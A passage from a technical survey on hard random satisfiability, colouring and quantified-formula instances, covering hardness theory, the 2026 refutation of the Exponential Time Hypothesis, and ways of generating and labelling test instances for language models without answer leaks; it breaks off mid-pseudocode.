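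There is also evidence that the number of solutions explains only part of the hardness peak. If the peak arose only because added constraints remove solutions but also expose dead ends earlier, then adding constraints while keeping the number of solutions fixed should make problems steadily easier. *A New Look at the Easy-Hard-Easy Pattern of Combinatorial Search Difficulty* reports an experiment that kept the number fixed, and the median search effort still rose and then fell for some search methods.

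### Model RB

Satisfiability and colouring are both constraint satisfaction problems, in which each variable takes one of d values and each constraint forbids some combinations of values. In *An empirical study of phase transitions in binary constraint satisfaction problems*, Prosser generated random problems whose constraints each involve two variables. The adjustable parameter was the tightness p, the share of value pairs that each constraint forbids. Difficulty rose sharply at a critical tightness.

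This simple generator has a flaw. If d and p stay fixed while the number of variables grows, then for many settings some variable will almost certainly have all its values ruled out by chance. Large instances are then unsolvable for a trivial reason. Ke Xu and Wei Li removed the flaw in 2000 with Model RB, in which the number of values grows with the number of variables. It has n variables with d = n^a values each, and r n ln n constraints of tightness p. The expected number of solutions is

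E = d^n (1 − p)^(r n ln n), so ln E = n ln n · (a + r ln(1 − p)).

The bracket changes sign at p = 1 − e^(−a/r). For 3-SAT, the same calculation gives only an upper bound, but Xu and Li proved that it gives the exact threshold for Model RB. With two variables per constraint, their proof requires a > 1/2 and a critical tightness of at most 1/2. Because the variables have so many values, rare instances with huge numbers of solutions no longer distort the average, and κ is exactly 1 at the threshold.

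Suppose there are 59 variables with 26 values each (a is about 0.8) and each constraint forbids a quarter of the pairs. The formula then gives a threshold of about 670 constraints. An evaluator can recalculate the threshold for a larger size, whereas the small-size corrections for 3-SAT had to come from experiments. The theorem still describes the limit of large n, so the balance of solvable and unsolvable instances is worth checking at the size in use.

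### Latin squares with holes

A Latin square of order n is an n × n grid in which each of n symbols appears once in every row and once in every column, like a finished sudoku without the boxes. The generator makes a random complete square and erases some entries, and the solver has to fill the holes. The number of holes is the adjustable parameter.

When a square has few holes, most of them have only one possible symbol, and unit propagation fills them. When it has very many, it can be completed in so many ways that a solver easily finds one. The hard squares lie in between, with roughly one-third of the cells empty for orders around 30. Achlioptas, Gomes, Kautz and Selman, who introduced the generator in 2000, found that the number of holes at the peak grows approximately as n^1.55 for squares of order n. The number of cells grows as n², so the fraction of cells that are empty at the peak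 falls as the squares get larger.

Restoring the erased entries solves every instance, so the hardness peak can't come from a change between solvable and unsolvable instances. The peak coincides with a rapid change in the backbone, which here means the share of holes that have the same symbol in every completion.

### Random quantified formulas

The problems so far are all in NP, so a "yes" answer has a short witness. This is not known to hold for quantified formulas of the form ∀X ∃Y F, which are true if, for every assignment to the variables in X, some assignment to the variables in Y satisfies F. A single assignment doesn't prove such a formula true, because each of the 2^A assignments to the A variables in X may need a different assignment to Y. The lack of a known short witness makes the family interesting for oversight by debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

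*New Models for Generating Hard Random Boolean Formulas and Disjunctive Logic Programs*, by Amendola, Ricca and Truszczynski, builds on a generator by Chen and Interian. That generator fixes the number of variables in each of two sets, X and Y, and how many literals each clause takes from each set. As the number of clauses grows, the formulas change from mostly true to mostly false, and the hardest ones are near this change.

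In the controlled version by Amendola and colleagues, each literal over X appears in exactly one clause, together with, say, three random literals over Y. With A variables in X there are 2A clauses. Any assignment to X satisfies half of them and leaves A clauses of three literals, which form a random 3-SAT formula over the E variables in Y. The ratio A/E is the parameter, and the 3-SAT threshold gives bounds on where the formulas change:

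- If A/E is above 4.267, even one fixed assignment to X almost always leaves an unsatisfiable formula, so the quantified formula is false.
- If A/E is below half of that, about 2.13, a single assignment to Y almost always satisfies all 2A clauses at once, whatever the values in X, so the quantified formula is true.

The change from true to false must happen between these two values. Amendola and colleagues found in experiments that the controlled formulas can be significantly harder than Chen and Interian's.

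They also introduced another parameter, t, the number of random formulas joined by "or" inside the quantifiers. Raising t can make the solving time grow exponentially even with the number of variables fixed. Raising t also changes how often each answer occurs. For ordinary SAT, if one formula is satisfiable with probability p, at least one of t formulas is satisfiable with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. With five formulas, half the instances are satisfiable when p is only 13%, so an evaluator who wants an even split needs a higher clause density than with one formula.

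### What a second family adds

A model that does well on random 3-SAT may have a general search method, or may only have had a lot of practice with clauses. Testing it on a second family of problems helps to tell which. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine adjustable families, including satisfiability and colouring, and report in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that gains in one did not carry over to the others.

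Colouring problems are also easy to reword as everyday situations. In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) described the same graphs as friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt, or as cities on a highway network that each need a monument, and found that the wording changed the models' error rates.

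The NP-complete families all translate into one another, so a general method for one would work for all of them, though the translated instance would be larger. Completing a Latin square, for example, is a colouring problem in which the cells are vertices, edges join cells in the same row or column, and some cells already have their colour. One textbook translation turns a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 217 clauses into a graph with about 1,400 vertices. Quantified formulas are the exception. SAT is a special case of them, but the obvious translation back into SAT needs a separate copy of the formula for every assignment to X, which means about a million copies when X has 20 variables.

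These translations preserve the answer to each instance but not the distribution of instances. A 3-SAT formula translated into a graph does not resemble a random graph, so a result about typical instances of one family does not carry over to typical instances of another. To compare a model's performance on two NP families fairly, an evaluator can translate both into SAT, run the same solver on them, and choose instances with similar conflict counts. The instances are then matched in difficulty only for that solver and those translations.

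## What is proved about hardness, and what the 2026 algorithms changed

A conflict count measures how hard an instance is for one solver. Mathematicians have proved more general results, but none shows that random formulas or graphs are hard for every algorithm. NP-completeness concerns the worst instances of a problem. Lower bounds on proof length apply only to solvers that reason in a particular way, though most SAT solvers do. Results about the distances between solutions apply only to algorithms whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

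### NP-completeness and random instances

Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete by turning the run of any NP checking procedure into a formula whose clauses encode each step. A generator that picks clauses at random practically never produces such a formula. So even if P and NP differ, random 3-SAT could be easy at every density.

Some NP-complete problems are easy on random instances. A Hamiltonian cycle is a closed route along a graph's edges that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. In 1987 Bollobás, Fenner and Frieze published a polynomial-time algorithm that almost always finds such a cycle in a large random graph if there is one.

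### Refutations by resolution

Resolution is a proof system with a single rule. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, the rule merges them into a clause made of all their other literals:

from (A ∨ x) and (B ∨ ¬x), infer (A ∨ B).

Any assignment that satisfies the first two clauses also satisfies the third. A resolution refutation is a sequence of such steps that ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true.

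Adding the clauses (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) makes the four-clause formula used earlier to explain clause learning unsatisfiable. The resulting formula has a five-step refutation, and its first two steps are the same two that produced the learned clause in that example.

| Step | Clauses merged | Variable dropped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) and (x2 ∨ ¬x4) | x4 | (¬x1 ∨ x2 ∨ ¬x3) |
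| 2 | the result of step 1 and (x2 ∨ x3) | x3 | (¬x1 ∨ x2) |
| 3 | the result of step 2 and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2) | x2 | (¬x1) |
| 4 | (x1 ∨ ¬x2) and (x1 ∨ x2) | x2 | (x1) |
| 5 | the results of steps 3 and 4 | x1 | the empty clause |

Clause-learning solvers derive every learned clause this way, so, like DPLL, they need at least as long to answer "no" as it takes to write out the shortest refutation. Solvers that also use other kinds of reasoning, such as elimination on equations, can avoid this limit.

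### Formulas with no short refutation

Haken proved the first exponential lower bound for resolution in 1985, using the pigeonhole formula. The formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. It has one variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, so ten holes give 110 variables and 561 clauses. The formula is clearly unsatisfiable, since there are more pigeons than holes, but the length of its shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. Cook had already found polynomial-length proofs in a stronger system, which can introduce new variables as abbreviations.

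Tseitin formulas are built from graphs. Each edge has a variable with the value 0 or 1, and each vertex has a charge of 0 or 1. The formula requires the edge values at every vertex to add up to its charge, modulo 2. For a triangle with edges a, b and c and charges 1, 0 and 0, the equations are

a + b = 1, b + c = 0, a + c = 0 (mod 2).

Adding up the equations counts every edge twice, so the left side is 0 modulo 2, but the right side is 1. The same argument shows that any graph with an odd total charge gives an unsatisfiable formula. In 1987 Urquhart proved that resolution refutations of these formulas have exponential length if the graph is an expander, meaning that every set of up to half the vertices has many edges leading out of it. Gaussian elimination refutes the same formulas quickly. Researchers have since used these formulas to test whether instances that are hard for solvers are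 also hard for language models.

Pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas are carefully constructed, but Chvátal and Szemerédi showed in 1988 that random formulas are also hard for resolution. For any k ≥ 3 and any fixed clause density at which almost all random k-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable, there is some ε > 0 such that, for almost every large formula with n variables, every resolution refutation has at least (1 + ε)^n clauses.

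### Why random formulas need long refutations

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson gave a simpler explanation in 1999. The width of a refutation is the number of literals in its longest clause. They proved that a formula with a short refutation also has a narrow one. Conversely, if a formula has n variables and at most k literals per clause, and every refutation has width at least w, then every refutation has length at least

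2^Ω((w − k)²/n).

Here Ω omits a constant factor. If w must be at least a fixed fraction of n, the exponent is proportional to n, so the length is exponential in n.

Random formulas need wide refutations because small sets of their clauses overlap very little. The proof measures each clause C in a refutation by the smallest number of original clauses that together imply C.

1. An original clause costs 1. The empty clause costs a lot, because any small enough set of clauses from a random formula is satisfiable.
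2. A merged clause costs at most as much as its two parents together. The cost therefore cannot jump from very low to very high in one step, and some clause C has a middling cost.
3. Take a smallest set of original clauses that implies C, and suppose a variable x occurs in only one clause F of that set and not in C. Without F the set no longer implies C, so some assignment satisfies the rest of the set but makes C false, and F must be false too.
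4. Flipping x makes F true and changes nothing else. The whole set now holds while C is false, which is a contradiction.

So C contains every variable that occurs in only one clause of the set. In a sparse random formula, any set of medium size has many such variables, so C is wide.

These theorems give no useful lower bound for a formula with 300 variables, because ε can be tiny. They also cover only resolution. Another method, based on matrix eigenvalues, refutes random 3-SAT formulas in polynomial time once they have around n^1.5 clauses. At a fixed density, nobody knows of any polynomial-time method for refuting them.

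### Clustering and the overlap gap

A satisfiable formula has no refutation, so these bounds don't directly explain why its solutions are hard to find. Another line of work studies how far apart the solutions are. When a random formula has few clauses, changing a few variables at a time is usually enough to get from one solution to another. At higher densities, the solutions form clusters, as the colourings of a random graph do, and moving between clusters means changing a sizeable share of the variables at once.

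For formulas with long clauses, the clusters appear at about the density where the known algorithms stop working. Kızıldağ reviews these results in *Sharp Thresholds for the Overlap Gap Property*. For large k, random k-SAT formulas are satisfiable up to a density of about 2^k ln 2, but the best known polynomial-time algorithm finds solutions only up to about 2^k ln k / k. With k = 20 and the smaller terms ignored, formulas are satisfiable up to about 727,000 clauses per variable, but the algorithm works only up to about 157,000. Above the lower density, the solutions fall into exponentially many clusters, each containing an exponentially small fraction of the solutions. Many researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm works above this density.

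Clustering alone does not prove this. The binary perceptron, another random constraint problem, has extreme clustering at every density, including densities where fast algorithms solve it. In random 3-SAT, the cavity method puts the onset of clustering at a density of about 3.86, yet local search finds solutions quickly up to about 4.2.

The overlap gap property is a more precise condition that does rule out some algorithms. In its simplest form, it means that any two solutions are either close together or far apart. In a formula with 1,000 variables, for example, the property would hold if every two solutions differed in either fewer than 100 variables or more than 300.

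Such a gap defeats any stable algorithm, meaning one whose output changes only slightly when a single clause changes. If we replace the clauses of a random formula one at a time until none of the originals is left, the first and last formulas are independent, so the algorithm's outputs for them are typically far apart. Since the output changes only slightly at each step, it must at some point be an intermediate distance from the first output. If no solution of any formula along the way is at that distance from a solution of the first, the algorithm must have failed on at least one of the formulas.

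Stronger versions of the property rule out sets of m solutions that are all about equally far from one another. Kızıldağ proved that when k grows slowly with n, the symmetric version of this gap appears at a density of 2^k ln 2 / m. Pairs therefore give a barrier only in the upper half of the satisfiable range, and larger sets extend it to lower densities. The table lists densities above which particular methods provably fail when k is large.

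| Method | Density from which it fails |
|---|---|
| Survey propagation guided decimation, which fixes variables using estimates from the cavity method | about 2^k ln k / k |
| Low-degree polynomials, which compute each variable's value with a simple formula in the input | about 4.911 · 2^k ln k / k |
| WalkSAT, a local-search solver | C · 2^k (ln k)² / k for some constant C |

None of these bounds applies to clauses of three literals, which most test-makers use. The overlap gap can also occur in easy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points of a random graph. XOR-SAT has the gap too, but elimination can still solve it because elimination is not a stable method, since changing one equation can change the whole solution.

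### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, every known algorithm for 3-SAT took exponential time in the worst case. The best deterministic one needs about 2^(0.4092n) steps, or 1.33^n, for a formula with n variables. Researchers had been lowering the constant in the exponent for decades. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that there is a limit to this, so that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in 2^(cn) steps.

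Researchers used ETH to show that other problems were hard. According to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), ETH implied that trying every set of k vertices is an essentially optimal way to find k mutually connected vertices in a graph. Such conclusions have lost their support but may still be true.

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own a day later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens. For any fixed clause length k, both algorithms solve k-SAT in time

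2^O(n log log n / √log n),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every constant c. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, and researchers have already built interactive proofs on them.

Simpler proofs followed within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass then posted an 18-page proof that needs no outside results. They used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and proof approaches.

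The new running time carries over to three-colouring, because the translation into SAT needs only three variables per vertex and clauses of at most three literals. But Computational Complexity notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, a close relative of number partitioning, because their translations into 3-SAT add too many variables.

### How the new algorithm saves time

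*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's algorithm works. The algorithm divides the clauses into groups and gives each group its own copies of the variables it uses. Equality tests require the copies of a variable to agree. The groups become the vertices of a graph in which every pair of vertices is joined, and the tests become bits on its edges. Counting solutions then means summing a product of tables over all settings of these bits.

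Trying every setting would take too long, so the algorithm rewrites groups of equality tests as sums and differences of terms. Each term takes less computation to evaluate in its own order. The algorithm then merges vertices and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

Each level of this recursion squares K, the number of vertices the method handles, and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 1/√2. After ten levels, log K is about 1,000 times as large and the exponent per bit is 1/32 of what it was. The exponent per bit is therefore proportional to 1/√log K. K can be at most a fixed power of the formula's size, which gives the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that replaces a formula that has many clauses with a collection of sparser ones.

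### Where the new algorithms would overtake the old

The savings grow extremely slowly. If the logarithms are to base 2 and the constant hidden by the O-notation is 1, the exponent for 1,000 variables is 1.05n, which is worse than trying every assignment. The exponent drops below 0.4092n only at around 2^470 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

The real constants are much worse. Majdoddin calculated the sizes at which Anthropic's algorithm would outperform the best existing ones, then improved the algorithm to reduce those sizes.

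| Problem | As published | With Majdoddin's improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Counting solutions, 1 clause per variable | 2^33,858 clauses | about 2^420 clauses |
| Counting solutions, 4.26 clauses per variable | 2^552,042 clauses | 2^10,766 clauses |
| General 3-SAT | 2^(2.2·10^12) variables | 2^(8.6·10^9) variables (estimate) |

The calculations leave out some smaller terms in the running time, so the true sizes are larger. For the second row, which is close to the hardness peak, the number of clauses has more than 3,000 digits even after the improvements. OpenAI's algorithm would need even larger inputs. Szeider calculated that the version in its main text does an exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than about 2^(10^10) variables. A version in an appendix does the same on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

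Majdoddin proved that no algorithm that merges vertices in a grid, as Anthropic's does, can beat existing methods on general 3-SAT instances with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. Making this approach practical would therefore take a new idea, because better constants cannot get below that limit.

### The Satisfiability Hypothesis

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), writing as the MIT Hardness Group, propose replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. SH states that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves all CNF formulas of length L in time O(2^(L^(1 − ε))). Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables n in place of L.

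SH rules out an exponent such as n^0.99, but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, points out that it allows n/log n. The October 2026 algorithms do not contradict SH, because they divide n by less than √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

Most lower bounds that relied on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. If a translation turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of another problem of size about s^b, then SH rules out algorithms that solve instances of size L in time 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The translation into three-colouring has b = 1. For graphs with n vertices, ETH ruled out every three-colouring algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, while SH rules out only those with an exponent of at most n^(1 − ε) for some fixed ε > 0. Bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor in the exponent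 need a different assumption.

SH could fail too, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses that could replace it. For instance, if someone solved SAT in time 2^(L^0.9), researchers could still conjecture that it requires time 2^(L^c) for some positive c below 0.9.

### Instances with 10 to 1,000 variables

ETH and SH describe what happens as formulas grow without limit, so neither sets a minimum running time for formulas of any particular size. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would be consistent with SH but would solve any formula with 300 variables in about 90 billion steps, which a laptop can do in minutes. Nobody has found such an algorithm, but no theorem or standard hypothesis rules it out.

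The refutation doesn't make any formula with 10 to 1,000 variables easier to solve either. With ten variables, there are only 1,024 assignments to try. For larger formulas, the best guide to hardness is still the measured growth of solving time, which is about 3% per extra variable for complete solvers at the threshold. If that rate continues, a solver that needs one second for 300 variables will need about 30 years for 1,000.

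The lower bounds for resolution still hold, but they never applied to other methods. The new algorithms, for example, take only subexponential time to establish that a large random formula above the threshold is unsatisfiable. Proving that a formula is hard for every method is much more difficult. In 2025 a journal published a claimed proof that SAT requires what amounts to exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

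An evaluator who calls an instance hard can therefore mean only that it is hard for known methods, and should say which ones. A language model may use a method that the solver lacks. For example, a pigeonhole formula with 20 holes has 420 variables and is too hard for an ordinary clause-learning solver, but a model that recognises the pattern can prove it unsatisfiable by counting the pigeons and the holes.

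## Generating instances whose answer is known

An evaluator can get an answer key for satisfiability and colouring problems in two ways. One is to draw a random instance and run a solver on it, which limits the test to instances the solver can finish. The other is to choose a solution first and build the instance around it. Such a planted instance can be arbitrarily large, but careless planting makes the solution easy to find.

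### Labelling with a solver

Most tests of language models use a solver to find the correct answers. Hazra and colleagues labelled about 5,000 formulas with MiniSAT and used D4 to count each one's satisfying assignments. The formulas have at most ten variables, so this takes almost no time.

Running time becomes a serious problem at a few hundred variables. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) generated 1,000 formulas at the crossover point for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables. The median running time of their complete solver, which can also prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 extra variables. At that rate, a computer ten times as fast can handle only about 70 more variables in the same time.

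With a limit of ten hours per formula, the solver failed to finish two formulas with 575 variables and 117 with 600. Xu and colleagues then ran a local-search solver five times on each of these, for ten hours per run. It found no solutions, so they counted the formulas as unsatisfiable. This is not a proof, but it is a reasonable inference, since the local-search solver had needed less than a hundredth of that time on every 600-variable formula it solved.

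Satisfiable formulas are easier to label because a single satisfying assignment is enough. *A Study of Parallel Continuous Local Search* (2026) notes that a solver with local search quickly solves satisfiable threshold formulas with 450 to 650 variables. Survey propagation, an algorithm based on the cavity method, can solve formulas with 100,000 variables slightly below the threshold, at 4.2 clauses per variable.

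For unsatisfiable formulas at the threshold, about 600 variables is a realistic limit, and each formula can take hours. Extra clauses make refutation easier. In *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026), MiniSat solved 56 of 100 unsatisfiable formulas with 601 to 700 variables and seven clauses per variable, and an improved version solved 95.

An evaluator who drops unfinished formulas removes the hardest ones, most of which are unsatisfiable. The evaluator can get unsatisfiable formulas without a solver. Pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas are unsatisfiable by construction, and random formulas well above the threshold are almost always unsatisfiable. By the first-moment bound, a random formula with 300 variables and 1,800 clauses has a solution with probability below 10⁻¹⁴. The label is then practically certain, but an overseer has no refutation to check.

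### Planting, and how counting signs reveals the solution

The simplest way to plant a solution is to choose a random assignment, draw random clauses and reject every clause that the assignment makes false. This takes time proportional to the number of clauses, even for a million variables, and the evaluator knows a solution from the start. The Latin squares with holes also start from a known solution, the complete square.

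Naive planting does not produce typical satisfiable formulas. It draws each formula with a probability proportional to its number of solutions, so it favours formulas with many. It also leaves a trace in the signs of the literals. Under the planted assignment, each of a clause's three literals is true or false, which gives eight patterns, and the generator excludes only the one in which all three are false. Among the other seven, the first literal is true in four and false in three:

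TTT, TTF, TFT, TFF, FTT, FTF, FFT.

The same holds for the other two positions. A variable therefore appears with the sign that matches its planted value 4/7 of the time (57%) instead of the expected 50%.

Near the threshold, a variable appears in 3 × 4.267 = 12.8 clauses on average, about 7.3 times with the matching sign and 5.5 times with the opposite one. For a single variable, chance variation of about 3.6 often hides this difference of 1.8. Even so, giving every variable its more common sign gets about 70% of the values right, and about 87% at 20 clauses per variable.

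Partial information about a solution can help a solver a great deal. The solver in *A Study of Parallel Continuous Local Search* could not solve any of the threshold formulas alone, but it succeeded once the researchers fixed 15–20% of the variables at their values in a known solution. In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore found that, at 20 to 60 clauses per variable, the solver zChaff explored between 100 and 100,000 times fewer branches on naively planted formulas than on ordinary random ones.

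### Hiding two opposite solutions

Achlioptas, Jia and Moore fix this by rejecting clauses whose literals are all true or all false under the hidden solution. The opposite assignment, with every value reversed, is then also a solution. Each literal is true in three of the six remaining patterns, so counting signs gives no information about the solution. These formulas were almost as hard for the solver zChaff as ordinary random ones.

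Other programs did better. Survey propagation solved formulas with 10,000 variables up to a density of about 4.8, where ordinary formulas have no solutions. WalkSAT's median running time grew only polynomially with the number of variables. Although the signs are balanced individually, they are correlated in pairs, because two literals in the same clause have the same truth value in only two of the six patterns. Once a local search happens to set some variables in line with one of the two solutions, this correlation pulls neighbouring variables towards the same solution.

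### Deceptive planting

Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, plant one solution but make clauses with many true literals rarer. They give each pattern with t true literals a weight of q^t. Naive planting is the case q = 1. The signs are balanced when

(1 − q)(1 + q)² = 1,

which gives q ≈ 0.618. For smaller q, the more common sign is usually the wrong one. With q = 0.3, only 42% of literals are true under the planted assignment.

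In experiments at a density of 5.5, WalkSAT's median running time grew exponentially even for balanced formulas, and faster for deceptive ones. With q = 0.4, WalkSAT could not solve formulas of only 200 variables once the density exceeded about 5.

The method has two drawbacks. At lower densities, a deceptive formula has other solutions far from the planted one, and the misleading signs help a solver find them. The formulas become hard only once those solutions disappear, which for q = 0.5 happens at a density of at most 5.6. Anyone who knows about the bias can also use it to guess much of the planted solution. At q = 0.3 and a density of 5.5, setting every variable to its less common sign gets about 73% of the planted values right.

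Balanced formulas don't have this flaw, but Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, found that those with three literals per clause are easy for simulated annealing and belief propagation. Simulated annealing is a local search that gradually stops accepting steps that make things worse. Belief propagation repeatedly updates estimates of each variable's value from those of its neighbours.

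### Quiet planting

Planting is quiet if it leaves the statistical properties of the instances unchanged. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, showed that the obvious method of planting a graph colouring is quiet. This method gives each vertex a random colour, then adds random edges between vertices of different colours. All colours play the same role, so no single vertex's edges reveal its colour.

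Their cavity calculations indicate that large planted graphs are equivalent to ordinary random graphs up to an average degree close to the colouring threshold. Above the threshold, ordinary random graphs have no colouring, but a planted graph still has the one used to build it. With k colours, belief propagation starts to find the planted colouring when the average degree reaches (k − 1)².

| Colours | Colouring threshold | Degree at which the planted colouring becomes easy to find |
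|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.687 | 4 |
| 4 | 8.901 | 9 |
| 5 | 13.669 | 16 |
| 6 | 18.880 | 25 |

Planted three-colouring is therefore easy at every degree, and with four colours there is almost no hard range above the threshold. An evaluator who wants large, hard planted graphs should use at least five colours. None of the algorithms that Krzakala and Zdeborová tried could efficiently find planted colourings in the range between the two degrees.

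The method does not carry over directly to random satisfiability, where each variable's mix of positive and negative literals already favours one value. In their 2012 paper, Krzakala and colleagues solved this by controlling how many clauses have one, two or three true literals. Let p₂ be the share with exactly two. For half of all literals to be true, the shares with one and three must be

p₁ = 0.75 − p₂/2 and p₃ = 0.25 − p₂/2.

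For 3-SAT, their expression for the density above which belief propagation finds the planted solution then simplifies to 3/(8p₂²). The balanced formulas with q = 0.618 have p₂ = 0.354, so the solution is easy to find at densities above 2.99, well below the threshold. With p₂ = 0.1, the limit rises to 37.5, so there is a wide range of densities where belief propagation doesn't find the solution.

### Parity, and why it needs noise

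The limit disappears at p₂ = 0. Every clause then has an odd number of true literals, either one or three, and neither single signs nor pairs carry any information. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala (2013), in *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions*, measure this with distribution complexity, which is in effect the smallest number of literals in a clause that one must examine together to detect the planted assignment. It is 1 for naive planting, 2 for two opposite solutions and 3 for parity. Around n log n clauses are enough to make the planted solution unique, but for some distributions the best efficient algorithms they knew of needed n^(k/2), or n^1.5 for 3-SAT. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs fewer clauses but takes more time.

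But parity has a fatal weakness. If the clause (x1 ∨ ¬x2 ∨ x3) has an odd number of true literals, then

x1 + x2 + x3 = 0 (mod 2).

Every clause gives such an equation, and Gaussian elimination solves them all quickly. The remedy is to break the rule in a small share of clauses. With p₂ = 0.1, a tenth of the equations are wrong. This protects large formulas: with 1,000 variables, a random set of 1,000 equations is entirely correct with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶. It doesn't protect small ones, because with only 100 variables about one set of 100 equations in 38,000 is entirely correct, and a computer can try that many quickly.

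The table compares the methods. The last column gives the share of pairs of literals in the same clause that have the same truth value under the planted assignment. In the last two columns, 50% means no information.

| Planting method | Clauses with 1, 2 and 3 true literals | True literals | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 43%, 43%, 14% | 57% | 43% |
| Two opposite solutions | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 33% |
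| Balanced, q = 0.618 | 57%, 35%, 7% | 50% | 38% |
| Deceptive, q = 0.3 | 75%, 23%, 2% | 42% | 35% |
| Parity | 75%, 0%, 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Parity with noise, p₂ = 0.1 | 70%, 10%, 20% | 50% | 47% |

The last row is among the hardest known kinds of satisfiable 3-SAT formula. Schwardt and Budich (2026), in *Targeting Clause Type Distributions*, tested it at a density of 5. CaDiCaL, a leading clause-learning solver, could solve formulas with up to about 500 variables, while their new local-search solver, TSAT, reached about 1,500. TSAT searches for assignments that give a chosen mix of clause types. When they changed the formulas' mix to 65%, 10% and 25%, so that 53% of literals were true, TSAT solved every formula with up to 10,000 variables. So a small imbalance between true and false literals can make a planted formula far easier to solve.

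### Label leaks and balancing

A label leak is a feature of an instance that lets a model guess the answer without solving it. The most obvious is length. By the first-moment bound, at most 2.4% of random formulas with ten variables and 80 clauses are satisfiable, so a model that always answers "unsatisfiable" for formulas of this size will be right at least 97% of the time. The test by Hazra and colleagues covers densities from 1 to 11, so many of its formulas are this easy to guess.

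The evaluator can remove this leak by keeping equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas for each number of variables and clauses, ideally at the crossover point, where few have to be thrown away. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models lean towards answering "satisfiable" on *SATBench*, a set of 2,100 puzzles made from SAT formulas, so accuracy is also worth reporting separately for the two labels.

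Even then, some features of a formula help predict whether it is satisfiable. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on 61 quickly computed features of formulas at the crossover, and it predicted satisfiability correctly for 68–76% of them, depending on their size. A rule they derived from 100-variable formulas, using only two features, was right more than 65% of the time at every size up to 600 variables. One feature was the average imbalance between a variable's positive and negative literals, which tends to be larger in satisfiable formulas. The other came from a relaxed version of the problem in which variables can take values between 0 and 1. A model that scores 70% on a balanced yes/no test may therefore have done no search, so such a classifier is a better baseline than random guessing. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) uses matched pairs of formulas, which control for more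 of these features.

Mixing planted satisfiable formulas with random unsatisfiable ones creates a much bigger leak. Near the threshold, the squared difference between a variable's positive and negative appearances averages 12.8 in random formulas and 16.1 in naively planted ones. With 300 variables, this average alone can classify roughly nine in ten formulas correctly. It is safer to draw both classes from one generator and label them with a solver. Planting works better for search tasks, where every instance has a solution and the model must produce it.

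### A complete generator

The order of the clauses can also reveal the answer. Schwardt and Budich's published pseudocode outputs all clauses with one true literal first, then those with two, then those with three, and does not shuffle them. For a formula with 1,000 variables, 5 clauses per variable, and the 70%, 10%, 20% mix, the last 1,000 clauses contain only true literals, which reveal the values of about 95% of the variables. This order makes no difference to a local search that picks clauses at random, but it could help a language model, which reads the formula in order.

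The generator below avoids this by drawing the type of each clause separately. It limits the solver's number of conflicts instead of its running time, so the same seed gives the same test on any machine. It also counts the formulas the solver did not finish.

```
RANDOM_FORMULA(n, m, rng)
    F = empty list
    repeat m times
        V = 3 different variables from 1..n, in random order
        negate each variable in V with probability 1/2
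        join the three literals with "or" and add the clause to F
    return F

LABELLED_SET(n, m, pairs, max_conflicts, seed)
    rng = random number generator started from seed
    yes = empty list; no = empty list; unfinished = 0
    while yes or no has fewer than pairs entries
        F = RANDOM_FORMULA(n, m, rng)
        answer, evidence, conflicts = SOLVE(F, max_conflicts)
        if answer is "unfinished"
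            unfinished = unfinished + 1
        else if answer is "satisfiable" and yes has room
            check that the assignment in evidence satisfies F
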